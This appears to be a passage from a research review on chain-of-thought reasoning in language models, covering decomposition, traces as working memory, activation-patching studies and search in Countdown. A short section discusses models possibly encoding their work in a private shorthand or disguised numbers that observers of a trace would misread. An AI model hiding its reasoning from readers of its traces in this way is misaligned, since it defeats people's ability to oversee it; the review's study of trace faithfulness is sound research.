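and a model can work out how A bears on C from two relationships it has seen, even if A and C never occurred together. Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a chain, where the training data show only neighbouring pairs and the training objective includes a mild pull towards even odds. Asked directly about two distant variables, the ideal learner gives every value the same probability. If it goes through the variables in between, its estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the even odds, so it is always closer to the truth on average.

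Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea on networks of 100 variables, each with the value 0 or 1, in which some variables influence others. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from one network, but each sample showed only a few variables that were close together. They then tested the model on strongly related pairs that had never appeared in the same sample. It estimated their probabilities much better if it first wrote values for other variables. It did about as well when it chose those variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing the same number of irrelevant variables gave no such benefit, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement.

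The benefit also disappeared with some other kinds of training data. When each sample showed nearly all the variables, answering in steps was no better than answering directly. When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, the model never learned relationships reliable enough to chain together. Direct answers were almost perfect for related pairs of variables that had often appeared together in training.

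So whether a question needs decomposing depends on what a model has read as well as on the question. The effect is probably weaker in large models, which can combine some facts that rarely appear together without writing out intermediate steps, as Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did with uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. These experiments also used variables chosen because they depend strongly on each other. When the dependence is weak, even a correct chain of steps gives a model little more information than the base rate.

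### When the steps are hard to do or hard to choose

Kang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on six tasks, and the results show where splitting a problem into parts stops helping. All three models are far behind current ones, so the kinds of failure matter more than the scores.

GSM8K problems are easy to decompose. Kang and colleagues examined 50 of them and found that 49 could be solved by repeatedly finding an equation with one unknown and solving it. Questions in the second task require combining several facts scattered over up to 20 paragraphs. In 16 of the 20 failures they examined on this task, the model produced the right sub-question but answered it incorrectly. It split the question badly in only 4.

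In the third task, the model has to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours in the list. Accuracy rose by more than 20% when the worked examples included every value just before comparing it, so that the model didn't have to look it up earlier in the text. This again splits a step into smaller ones. But with enough training, Llama 2 did about as well without writing out steps. On lists longer than those in training, the models that wrote steps did worse than those that answered at once. A procedure that works only at the lengths the model was trained on fails the fourth test of the functional claim, at least for that model.

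The remaining tasks are planning air routes, stacking blocks, and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. In the last two, the hard part is choosing the right move. Subtracting 4 from 6 is easy, but nobody knows a simple rule for when to do it. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,200 solved Games of 24, and the model failed every test game, with or without intermediate steps. Decomposition shifts the difficulty to choosing the next step, and if that choice is as hard as the original problem, a single chain of steps helps little.

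### School arithmetic with a known structure

It is hard to tell whether a model has worked out which steps an ordinary word problem needs, because a program can't reliably check free-form solutions and the model may have seen the problem before. Ye, Xu and colleagues built iGSM, a generator of artificial school arithmetic problems, for their 2025 study *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1*. The generator keeps a graph of which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every written step. They estimate that it can produce more than 90 trillion different solution patterns, not counting differences in numbers and names.

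Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, give an example about manatees. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The solution is:

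1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

The number of organs per manatee doesn't appear in the problem, so the solver has to recognize that it is needed. The solver also has to ignore the walruses. Each of the five steps counts as one operation, and only this order works, because each quantity depends on the one before it.

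A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from the right inputs, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity to be found. It is minimal if it computes only the quantities needed for the answer. The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantities, even if their values happen to be right. In step 4, for example, adding the number of manatees to the number of ilea would fail, although that is also 21 + 18. But the checker doesn't check how the inputs are combined, so a trace that multiplies the right quantities in the wrong pairs passes with a wrong answer.

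Ye and colleagues trained models about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on problems of up to 15 operations. The models wrote the steps in a workable order and left out the needless ones. This looks like planning, because leaving out a needless step seems to require working out beforehand that the answer doesn't depend on it. The researchers also found evidence of planning in the models' activations, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal numbers. On problems of 23 operations, longer than any in training, 76.8% of the models' solutions were right in every step. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to reason rather than to recall templates.

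### Right answers with wrong steps

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the training with models of 124 million parameters. The team included Kambhampati, who objects to calling traces reasoning. They trained the main model only on valid, minimal traces. It solved nearly every problem within the training range, but only 83% at 20 operations and 58% at 23, well below the original result. At 23 operations, only 39.7% of its solutions had both a correct answer and a valid trace, and doubling the training barely changed that.

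The share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the arithmetic was right and every symbol was defined, so the mistake appeared only when the checker compared the trace with the problem. This is a problem for anyone who reads traces to find out how a model works, because a correct answer and a tidy trace were poor evidence of a correct derivation on unfamiliar problems.

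A correct answer after a faulty step is only weak evidence that the model got the answer from somewhere other than the trace. Puduppully and colleagues classified 377 traces with correct answers in which a step used the wrong input. In 234, the wrong input had the same value as the right one, or the step produced the right value anyway. In 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. One trace multiplied the number of a cheetah's mitral valves by the cell count of the wrong organ, but the number of valves was 0, so the product was 0 either way. A wrong value reached the final calculation in only 20 traces, and the answer still came out right. Most of the errors were therefore harmless, as one should expect when the traces are selected for having correct answers.

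The full counts also suggest that the trace affected the answer. On problems with 23 operations, the model answered correctly after 94% of its valid traces and about a third of its invalid ones. Harder problems could cause both invalid traces and wrong answers, so this correlation proves little without the experiments in which Puduppully and colleagues changed the traces.

### Leaving out needless steps

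Some models were first trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not, in a random workable order. These models learned to do the same. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of their traces left out all unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model. Skipping unneeded quantities is therefore partly a habit learned from the training examples. It also isn't essential for solving long problems. At 23 operations, the models trained on unnecessary steps answered 67% and 69% correctly in two runs, while the main model answered 58% correctly. Longer training traces may have prepared them better for long problems, though different runs of the main model also varied by about ten points.

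Every training question in iGSM asks for the last quantity in the graph, the one on which nothing else depends. A model that always computes towards the end of the graph will therefore seem to pick out what the question needs. In a second experiment, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of the problems but asked about a different quantity. If the manatee question asks only for salivary glands, steps 4 and 5 become unnecessary.

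The model sometimes wrote needless steps anyway. Among correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, the share of traces with such steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the needless quantities were intermediate results for the original question, so the model computed them out of habit. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality in iGSM comes from how the questions are posed.

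That conclusion goes further than their results support. More than 90% of the correct traces were still minimal for a kind of question that the model had never seen in training. Some of these traces may have required no planning, since a model could work towards the usual endpoint and stop when it reaches the quantity in question. But that method would often compute quantities that the answer doesn't need. The experiment shows that minimal traces on ordinary iGSM questions are poor evidence of planning, but not that the model can't select the steps it needs. It also doesn't affect the evidence from probes, because Puduppully and colleagues looked only at traces and answers.

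### Traces from the wrong problem

Next they paired each training problem with its correct answer and a trace from an unrelated problem. The resulting model wrote traces about the wrong things. Asked about a shark's bones, it wrote three steps in which canned peas, broth and chicken wings all equaled 0, and then correctly answered 11. None of its traces were valid, but it correctly answered 82% of the problems within the training range.

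Most of those problems were short, so this is weaker evidence against decomposition than it sounds. The table shows accuracy by number of operations and includes, for comparison, a model that Puduppully and colleagues trained to answer without any trace. The two shuffled conditions come from a further experiment.

| Operations | Valid traces | 10% shuffled | 30% shuffled | Swapped traces | No trace |
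|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 95% | 37% | 58% |
| 15 | 99% | 98.5% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| 20 | 83% | 84% | 44% | 17% | 18% |
| 23 | 58% | 60% | 28% | 17% | 18% |

Answering 0 every time would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. Beyond 15 operations, the model with swapped traces scored barely higher than that, and at every length the model with no trace did at least as well. The swapped traces were therefore useless, and the 82% measures what this network can do in a single pass. Traces matched to the problem's number of operations gave nearly the same scores, so extra tokens of the right form don't explain the benefit of valid traces. For problems of 10 operations or more, the trace's content mattered a lot. Corrupted traces did less harm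 in experiments with mazes, where a harder problem does not always need a longer chain of steps.

### Scrambled beginnings

Shuffling 10% of a trace did not lower the model's accuracy, although none of its traces could pass the checker. This result is easy to misread. Puduppully and colleagues put all the tokens from the first 10% of the trace's sentences into one block in random order and left the rest intact. Because the block had to end at the end of a sentence, it contained 21% of the tokens. In the 30% condition it contained 29%, which in the manatee problem covers the steps that establish 18 and 21 and leaves the other three steps readable.

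The scrambled block still contains the names and values from the original sentences, and later steps use them. In one trace from the 30% condition, the model correctly took 13 and 22 from the block and computed the answer in well-formed steps. In another, it took 5 instead of 19, then added 14 to get 19. The correct sum was 33, or 10 modulo 23. Every later calculation was right given that mistake, and the model answered 19 instead of 10, which suggests that it was relying on its own written steps.

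The model can also do without the beginning most easily. Early steps usually state constants or combine one or two numbers, and the model with no trace solved problems of up to four operations perfectly. The model could probably compute the first few values in a single pass and write them down in any order. This would explain why accuracy fell as the scrambled part grew. With 50% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations was 43%, still above the 25% without a trace. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled all the sentences, accuracy over the whole training range was only 67%, worse than the 88% without a trace.

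These results support decomposition fairly well. The small models needed ordered steps about the given problem to complete long calculations, though not all the steps had to be readable or correct. Puduppully and colleagues sensibly warn against extending their results directly to frontier models, since their networks were trained only on iGSM. They also changed what the models learned to write in training, but never altered a number in a half-finished trace to see whether the later steps would use the new number.

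## Working memory: intermediate results kept in tokens

When a model writes 340 and 68 before reaching 408, those numbers serve as memory only if later forward passes use them in the calculation. Puduppully and colleagues' small models seemed to use their own traces this way, but nobody tested this by changing a number in those traces.

### A memory that resets every ten seconds

Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory returns to what it was when they first entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. It would make sense for them to write down intermediate results, but they might do several sums in their head and record only the last. They might also use a private shorthand, so an observer could miss part of the work or misread it.

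The State over Tokens account treats a language model's growing text as its state, which in computing means whatever a process must hold to continue. Unlike a log, a state needs to contain only what the next step will use, and many different computations can produce the same state.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. The sequence starts with C_0 = 1 and continues by the rule

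C_n = C_0·C_{n−1} + C_1·C_{n−2} + … + C_{n−1}·C_0

Suppose a function adds one number to a list per call and has written 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. The next call uses all five to compute 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42, and writes only 42. Few people would say the earlier numbers explain how the function got 42, since none of the multiplications or additions appear. A function that worked out two numbers per call and wrote only the second would leave even fewer numbers to read. Another could write every number 10 too high, as in the disguised version of 17 × 24, and produce 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52.

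You can't tell from the written numbers which method the function used, either. Each Catalan number C_n is also the previous one multiplied by 2(2n − 1)/(n + 1), and 14 × 18/6 is again 42. A function that used this shorter rule would write the same sequence but read only the latest number. Changing an earlier number would distinguish the two functions. If someone replaces the 2 with a 3 just before the last call, the first function gets 14 + 5 + 9 + 5 + 14 = 47, while the second still gets 42. The test also works on the disguised sequence, where changing 12 to 13 should change the final 52 to 57.

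Levy and colleagues leave open whether real models use such disguises. They suggest that training on so much ordinary text may lead models to use words and numbers in roughly their usual sense, because a private code might take extra computation.

### Is the text the only memory?

Levy and colleagues argue that it is misleading to compare a language model's tokens to a person's scratchpad, because a scratchpad supplements the memory in the person's head, while the tokens are the "sole carrier" of state from one pass to the next. Their claim is right in the sense that the network could recompute everything else from the tokens.

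But this is a poor way to decide where a memory is. Levy and colleagues treat the random choices in sampling as fixed, so the whole trace follows from the question. By the same reasoning, the trace would store nothing, which nobody would conclude. It is better to look at what the later steps read. An attention head in layer 30 reads the activations that layer 29 produced at the earlier tokens' positions, rather than the tokens themselves, and these activations can hold much more than the word. In "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, together", the activations at "together" may already encode 408. To match this, the person at the whiteboard would have to reread the board after every reset, have the same thoughts at each word as before, and consult those thoughts as well as the words.

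If the model doesn't write an intermediate result down, only the layers after the one that computed it can use it, and computation in filler dots has the same limit. A written token goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can process it.

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found direct evidence of such unwritten memory. They gave models a row of identical items to count. Without changing the text, they then replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items, in all but the lowest layers, with activations from a row of a different length. When the row continued, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b counted on from the other row's total in 10 of 13 cases, Google's Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. If later positions used only the visible tokens, the replacement would have had no effect.

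Dai and Fan did the same with lists of swaps among objects, much like the swaps of the five cups. The replacement moved Gemma's immediate answers towards the outcome of the other list in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, against 13% to 39% for a sham edit. This effect is weaker than the one on counting, but the unwritten state still mattered for immediate answers. When Gemma wrote a trace before answering, it went through the written swaps again and rebuilt the state from them, and the replacement lost its effect in 38 of 39 cases. In both experiments the replaced activations belonged to tokens of the question, not of a trace, but attention works the same way on both.

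### Overwriting a carry

The most direct test of written memory is in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025). A variable in a program is a named place for a value, and if the value changes, every later line that uses the variable gets the new one. To find out whether numbers in a trace behave this way, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on two tasks, with up to 90,000 training problems for each problem size.

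One task was long multiplication. The traces gave the digit and carry for each product of two digits, then the partial products, and then their sums. The other task was to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. The best total for a square is its own number plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left. For a grid with 15 and 5 in the first row and 41 and 61 in the second, the best totals are 15 and 20 in the first row and 56 and 117 in the second. The trace was a second grid containing these totals.

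When Zhu and colleagues trained the model to answer immediately, its accuracy began to fall when both numbers had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, it was almost always right. Immediate answers also failed on the grids as the number of intermediate totals grew.

For the intervention, the researchers took the model's own traces for problems with two four-digit numbers or a four-by-four grid. In each trace, they replaced one number with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They also calculated the answer the model should give if it used the new number.

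One of these traces included 8493 × 7. Working from the right, the steps are:

1. 3 × 7 = 21, so the digit is 1 and the carry is 2.
2. 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 6.
3. 4 × 7 + 6 = 34, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 3.
4. 8 × 7 + 3 = 59, which completes 59451.

Zhu and colleagues changed the first carry from 2 to 4. The second step then becomes 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, so its digit is 7 instead of 5. Its carry is still 6, so nothing else changes and the result should be 59471. The model wrote 59471, using the changed carry instead of recomputing 3 × 7 and restoring the 2.

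In multiplication, the model's answer matched the one calculated from the edited numbers in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. If the edits had merely confused the model, it would almost never have produced the right seven or eight digits. This is strong evidence that the model used its written numbers as memory. The 74% somewhat overstates how often it calculated with them, because Zhu and colleagues sometimes overwrote the final product at the end of the trace, and the model then only had to copy it.

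The failures fall into a few kinds:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut and ignored the stored value | 1,291 |
| It added the partial products incorrectly | 767 |
| A partial product disagreed with its own digits | 496 |
| Other errors | 62 |

Most shortcuts occurred when one of the factors was 0 or 1. In a trace that included 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the original result for the line. It had apparently copied 7967 and appended the zeros instead of assembling the result from the digits it had just written. The carry is always 0 when multiplying by 1, so the model never needed to read it during training. A single trace can therefore contain some numbers that the model uses as memory and others that it writes but never uses.

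The success rate was clearly higher on the grids, but the comparison may overstate the grid result. The best path through a four-by-four grid crosses only 7 of its 16 squares, and many changes to the other squares should not affect the answer. In the small grid above, changing 20 to 25 still gives 117 because 56 is larger, so a model could pass that case without reading the changed number.

A more serious limit is that Zhu and colleagues taught the model this procedure. They trained it on tens of thousands of traces in one fixed layout, where the later numbers always followed from the earlier ones. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to use written numbers as variables, but not that a reasoning model does so in traces it developed under an outcome reward, where nobody prescribed the layout.

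### Dropping the words and keeping the numbers

If a trace is a store of intermediate results, most of its words should be dispensable. Zhu and colleagues removed "Calculate", "digit", "carry" and similar words from the multiplication traces, so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". A model trained on the shortened traces did about as well as one trained on full traces, and sometimes better. This doesn't show that a model trained on full traces makes no use of the words. In that model, they could still mark what each number is for, which the shortened traces indicate by position.

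The numbers don't have to be text either. In another version, a single latent token replaced the digit and carry of each step. This token was a list of 20 zeros and ones, ten for the digit and ten for the carry, that went into the network in place of a word. The second step of 8493 × 7 gives the digit 5 and carry 6, so the entry for 5 in the first ten and the entry for 6 in the second ten were 1, and the rest were 0. One added layer turned this list into an input for the network, and another predicted the next list from the network's final activations.

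Accuracy on multiplication barely changed, and on pairs of five-digit numbers it was slightly higher than with full traces. On the grids, where each latent token had to hold a total of up to five digits, accuracy fell by as much as 9%. These latent tokens are more a change of notation than a new kind of memory, because training specified exactly which value each one should hold, and that value still re-entered the model at the first layer.

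Zhu and colleagues then packed two neighbouring totals of a five-by-five grid into one latent token, so the model had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between tokens instead of one. It could still work out totals of one or two digits, but it got almost all the larger ones wrong. In both the easy and hard versions, probes could read the next value from the activations only from about layer 20 onwards. The network seems to use most of its layers to work out each value, leaving few for a second calculation in the same pass. A written memory therefore works only if the model has little enough to calculate between one stored result and the next. Xu and Sato's models ran into a similar limit when they had too few written steps.

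### Copying activations out of a failed trace

A trace can go wrong while the activations behind it still contain useful information. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They ran each model twice on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, once with written steps and once with an instruction to give only the number. They then used activation patching, which meant copying the activations of one trace token at one layer into the last position of the answer-only prompt at the same layer and letting the model continue.

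Meta's Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with written steps and 8.7% without them. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copy led to the right answer. These problems include 205 of the 211 that Llama got wrong with written steps.

The detailed results suggest that the number of attempts partly explains the successes, although the paper's title implies that the solution was there all along. A trace of 150 tokens allows more than 2,000 different copies, and a problem counted as a success if one of them worked. Chance does not explain everything, since about 8% of copies succeeded in the median failed trace. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations behind successful copies with random numbers of the same overall size, only 20.7% still worked. The content of the activations therefore mattered, but it was not necessarily the answer.

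Many of the copies made Llama write out a new solution despite the instruction not to. These solutions were right 62.5% of the time. When Llama replied with little more than a number, it was right only 10.8% of the time, hardly better than the 8.7% without any copying. If the activations had often held a finished answer, the short replies should have been right much more often.

One problem is to find how many additional hours a plane needs for an additional 2,000 miles if it flies 1,200 miles in 3 hours. In its trace, Llama correctly found 5 hours, but then subtracted the first 3 and got 2. Copying the activations at the word "Rate", early in the trace, led Llama to write a new solution that ended at 5. Llama most likely tried again from a point before its mistake.

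The wider pattern fits this. When the model had enough room to write, copying from the best single place in the first quarter of the trace led to the right answer in 80% of problems, compared with at most 24% for each later quarter. The control with random numbers doesn't show how often Llama would solve these problems by writing thousands of fresh traces, which would be a useful comparison.

Copying activations from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time in Llama, while copying them from numbers used as inputs to a calculation succeeded only 13.2% of the time. Copies from numbers mostly made Llama reply with just a number, which was usually wrong. The activations at a number may store an intermediate result and still be a bad starting point for a solution, so this finding may be compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, who could drop the words and keep the numbers.

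In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran a similar experiment on a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion parameters. They took the outputs of individual attention heads from a run with written steps and copied them into a run without steps, at the point just before the answer. Copying one head at a time made no meaningful difference. When they copied the most influential heads together, the model's predictions moved towards those it makes after writing steps, while random activations had no such effect.

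Patching in activations from a different problem also shifted the predictions, though less. Those activations can't have contained the intermediate results of the problem being solved, so part of what patching transfers must be more general, such as a disposition to work in steps or to produce a certain kind of answer. Patching a trace's activations into another run is therefore weaker evidence about memory than overwriting a number, because a successful patch doesn't show which information changed the prediction.

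### Memory blocks

Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, replaced the written trace with a series of special tokens, appended to the question in groups called memory blocks. The blocks are the same for every problem, so their text stores nothing about the problem, and any intermediate results must be in the activations. The network processes all the blocks in one pass, so they are filler tokens with special training.

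That training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next step of a worked solution after each block. Its input includes the question and the blocks so far but none of the earlier written steps, so the information it needs must come from the blocks' activations. The second stage drops the worked solutions and trains the model to give the final answer after every block. Aichberger and Hochreiter trained three small models this way on 386,000 school mathematics problems, and the table shows their accuracy on GSM8K. Coconut is an earlier method that feeds the network's activations back in, one step at a time, instead of words.

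| Model | Immediate answer | Coconut | Memory blocks | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.9% | 36.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

Memory blocks closed much of the gap between immediate answers and written steps in the two smaller models, but less than half of it in the largest. They were also much faster than written steps, with the 3B model beginning its answer after 28 milliseconds instead of 754. Aichberger and Hochreiter also report a score that counts a problem as solved if the answer after any of the blocks is right. On this score, blocks slightly beat written steps in the 1B model, but achieving that in practice would require a way to pick the right answer.

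It is less clear that the blocks work as a memory for successive steps. During training, their activations came to differ between blocks and between questions, which is consistent with holding intermediate results but does not show that they do. The 1B model's accuracy also stayed close to 43% across a wide range of block counts, although longer problems should need more blocks if each held one result. Some of the gain may come from training on the worked solutions, which the models that answered immediately did not receive.

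The results show that a trace can provide at least part of its benefit without readable intermediate results. GSM8K is a favourable test for memory blocks because most of its problems need only a few steps. On long chains of dependent steps, memory blocks have the same limit as other filler tokens.

### What digit spans measure

Psychologists use "working memory" for the ability to hold information in mind and do something with it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave standard psychological tests of this ability to six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The human scores used for comparison are rough estimates from published studies.

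| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | 0–83% | 0% |
| Check sums while remembering digits | 92–99% | 53% |
| Judge sentences while remembering words | 66–98% | 48% |
| Recognise a symbol from three turns ago | 67–85% | 75% |

People can usually repeat about seven digits forwards and five backwards. As de Langis and colleagues point out, a person has to remember the digits once the experimenter has read them out, whereas a model still has them in its input. A model's success at repeating 50 digits therefore shows that attention can reliably find and copy earlier tokens. This result is relevant because a trace can't work as memory without that ability, but it doesn't show that the model's memory is seven times as large as a person's.

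The digit tests also supply the items to remember, whereas a model solving a problem has to decide which results to write down, compute them correctly and use them at the right moment. A model could repeat 50 digits perfectly and still never write down a carry when doing arithmetic. Reversing the digits is closer to working with stored information, and the smaller models did badly at it.

People with a large working memory also tend to be better at other things, such as adapting to a new rule. One test of this adaptability has people sort cards by a hidden rule, which they must work out from feedback, and notice when the rule changes. People typically get 70% to 80% right. All six models scored well below that, even when the instructions included a strategy. De Langis and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models, whose reasoning traces did not fully make up for the weakness. A high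 score on a memory test is therefore poor evidence of how well a model will use what it has stored.

### Counting identical items

In a long row of the same letter, such as "a, a, a, a", each item adds one to the total, but no token in the row contains the total. Dai and Fan asked 205 models to count the items in such rows and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

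If a reasoning trace serves as working memory, writing one should help a model. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. But capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

The likely reason is that a running count doesn't show where in the row to resume. A person with a pencil can cross off each letter, but a model can only add text at the end, and "25 so far" doesn't mark which of the identical letters was the 25th.

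Models do much better when the input has distinct words to refer to. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a chain of about 300 links from one word to another, more than three times its counting capacity. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with a counting capacity of 115, carried out 320 steps of a four-state machine with 97% accuracy. Dai and Fan also tested 13 models on tracking four objects through a series of swaps, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, 12 of them could handle more swaps, and the median increase was 4.6-fold. Written results seem to extend memory when the model can match each one to a place in the input.

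Dai and Fan also examined what the models wrote while counting. With a language model's help, they classified 697 traces that ended in a wrong number or no answer and 305 correct traces from counts near or above the models' capacities. In 434 of the failed traces, the answer did not follow from anything in the visible text. In 247, the model had counted its own copy of the row or its own numbered list instead of the row in the question, and half of these counts stopped at a round number. In another 140, the model kept checking until it reached the token limit.

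Only 80 of the correct answers came from rows longer than the model's capacity, and in 30 of these the trace contained no actual count. One model with a capacity of 132 stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct but can't have come from the written tally.

In some of the 30 cases, the model may have counted in text that Dai and Fan never saw, because some companies show only a paraphrase of the trace. Some of the correct answers may also be lucky, since a model whose estimate is usually off by one or two will sometimes hit the exact number. But even a lucky answer would come from an estimate in the activations and not from a written count. Written memory also helps little with this task, so 30 in 80 doesn't indicate how often a model ignores its written results in arithmetic.

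## Search in puzzles where every attempt can be checked

Kang and colleagues' Llama 2 failed every Game of 24 because splitting the game into steps doesn't settle which step to take. A solver with no good rule for choosing can still try a step, see where it leads, and go back if it leads nowhere. This is search, and it needs four things:

1. a set of possible states
2. moves that turn one state into another
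3. a test for success
4. a rule for what to try next

Countdown, a number puzzle named after a television game show, has all four in a simple form. The player gets a few numbers and a target. A state is the list of numbers still available. In each move, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of these numbers and replaces them with the result. The player wins if only one number is left and it equals the target.

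Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 5 and 7 and the target is 28. The obvious first move is 7 × 4 = 28, but the solver has to use every number, and 3 and 5 remain. There are 48 ways to continue from 3, 5 and 28, and none of them ends at 28, so the solver has to backtrack, or return to an earlier state. From the start, 3 + 4 = 7 leaves 5, 7 and 7. Then 7 × 5 = 35 leaves 7 and 35, and 35 − 7 = 28, which gives the solution (3 + 4) × 5 − 7.

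With four numbers, there are 6 pairs and 4 operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. Each allows 12 second moves, and each of those allows 4 third moves, which makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths. With five numbers, there are 46,080.

Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then returns to the most recent choice that still has untried options. Breadth-first search tries all the first moves before any second move. Either can use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how promising a state is, to decide what to try first and what to skip. One heuristic for Countdown is the distance between the sum of the remaining numbers and the target. In the example, 3, 5 and 28 add up to 36, which is 8 away, while 5, 7 and 7 add up to 19, which is 9 away. The dead end scores slightly better, so a solver that relies on this heuristic still needs to backtrack.

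A program can check every move in a written Countdown search, whereas in traces on ordinary mathematics someone has to judge and label what each step does.

### Training on failed attempts

Most text used to train language models shows finished solutions without the failed attempts. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, argued that models therefore never learn to recover from mistakes, and they trained one on whole searches. They wrote 12 solver programs, two depth-first and ten breadth-first, and ran them on 500,000 four-number puzzles with targets from 10 to 100. They recorded each search as text, listing the current numbers, each move and its result, each return to an earlier state, and each check against the target. They left the solvers' heuristics out of the text, so the network had to learn for itself which state to try next.

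In one of these puzzles, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A breadth-first trace reaches 30 and 12 early on, from 74 − 44 and 36 − 24. It then generates 24 other pairs of numbers before it returns to this pair and finds 30 − 12 = 18. To write such a trace, a model has to find this pair earlier in the text, so the search also depends on the text as memory.

Only 57% of the programs' searches found a solution. For comparison, Gandhi and colleagues trained a second model on correct solutions to all 500,000 puzzles, with no failed attempts. Both models were transformers with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of the puzzles, and the model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%.

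The searching model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it learned from. But those programs got the result of each move from a calculator, while the model had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per trace. The model didn't copy any single program, since the states it visited had an overlap of 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of the most similar program.

Further training on the model's own successful searches added about 5 percentage points, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches added about 6. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the programs had failed to solve when generating the data. Some of these puzzles may have been solvable by a different program from the one that failed. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve, whereas exactly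 imitating any one program would have solved none of them.

The results show that a transformer can carry out a search in its own text. They are weaker evidence about whether this is a good use of the text, because the searching model could make many attempts within its limit of 4,096 tokens, while the other model wrote a single short solution.

### Going back or starting afresh

A model that writes only solutions, without the dead ends, can also search in a sense if it gets several independent attempts and something checks them. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with written search at equal compute. They trained one small transformer on written depth-first searches and another on only the correct solutions from those searches. The first model wrote one long trace. The second sampled many solutions and counted as successful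 if any of them was right.

The compute for n attempts of T tokens each is

n · L · (c·T + d·T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network, and c is the fixed cost of a token in each layer. The last term is the cost of attention, which grows with the square of the length because every token attends to all earlier ones. One trace of 4,096 tokens therefore costs about eight times as much in attention as eight traces of 512, although the number of tokens is the same.

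Qin and colleagues found that independent attempts outperformed backtracking on Countdown at every compute budget, but backtracking did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. They tested 200 puzzles of each kind, so small differences would be unreliable, but the ordering held across four model sizes from 3 to 144 million parameters.

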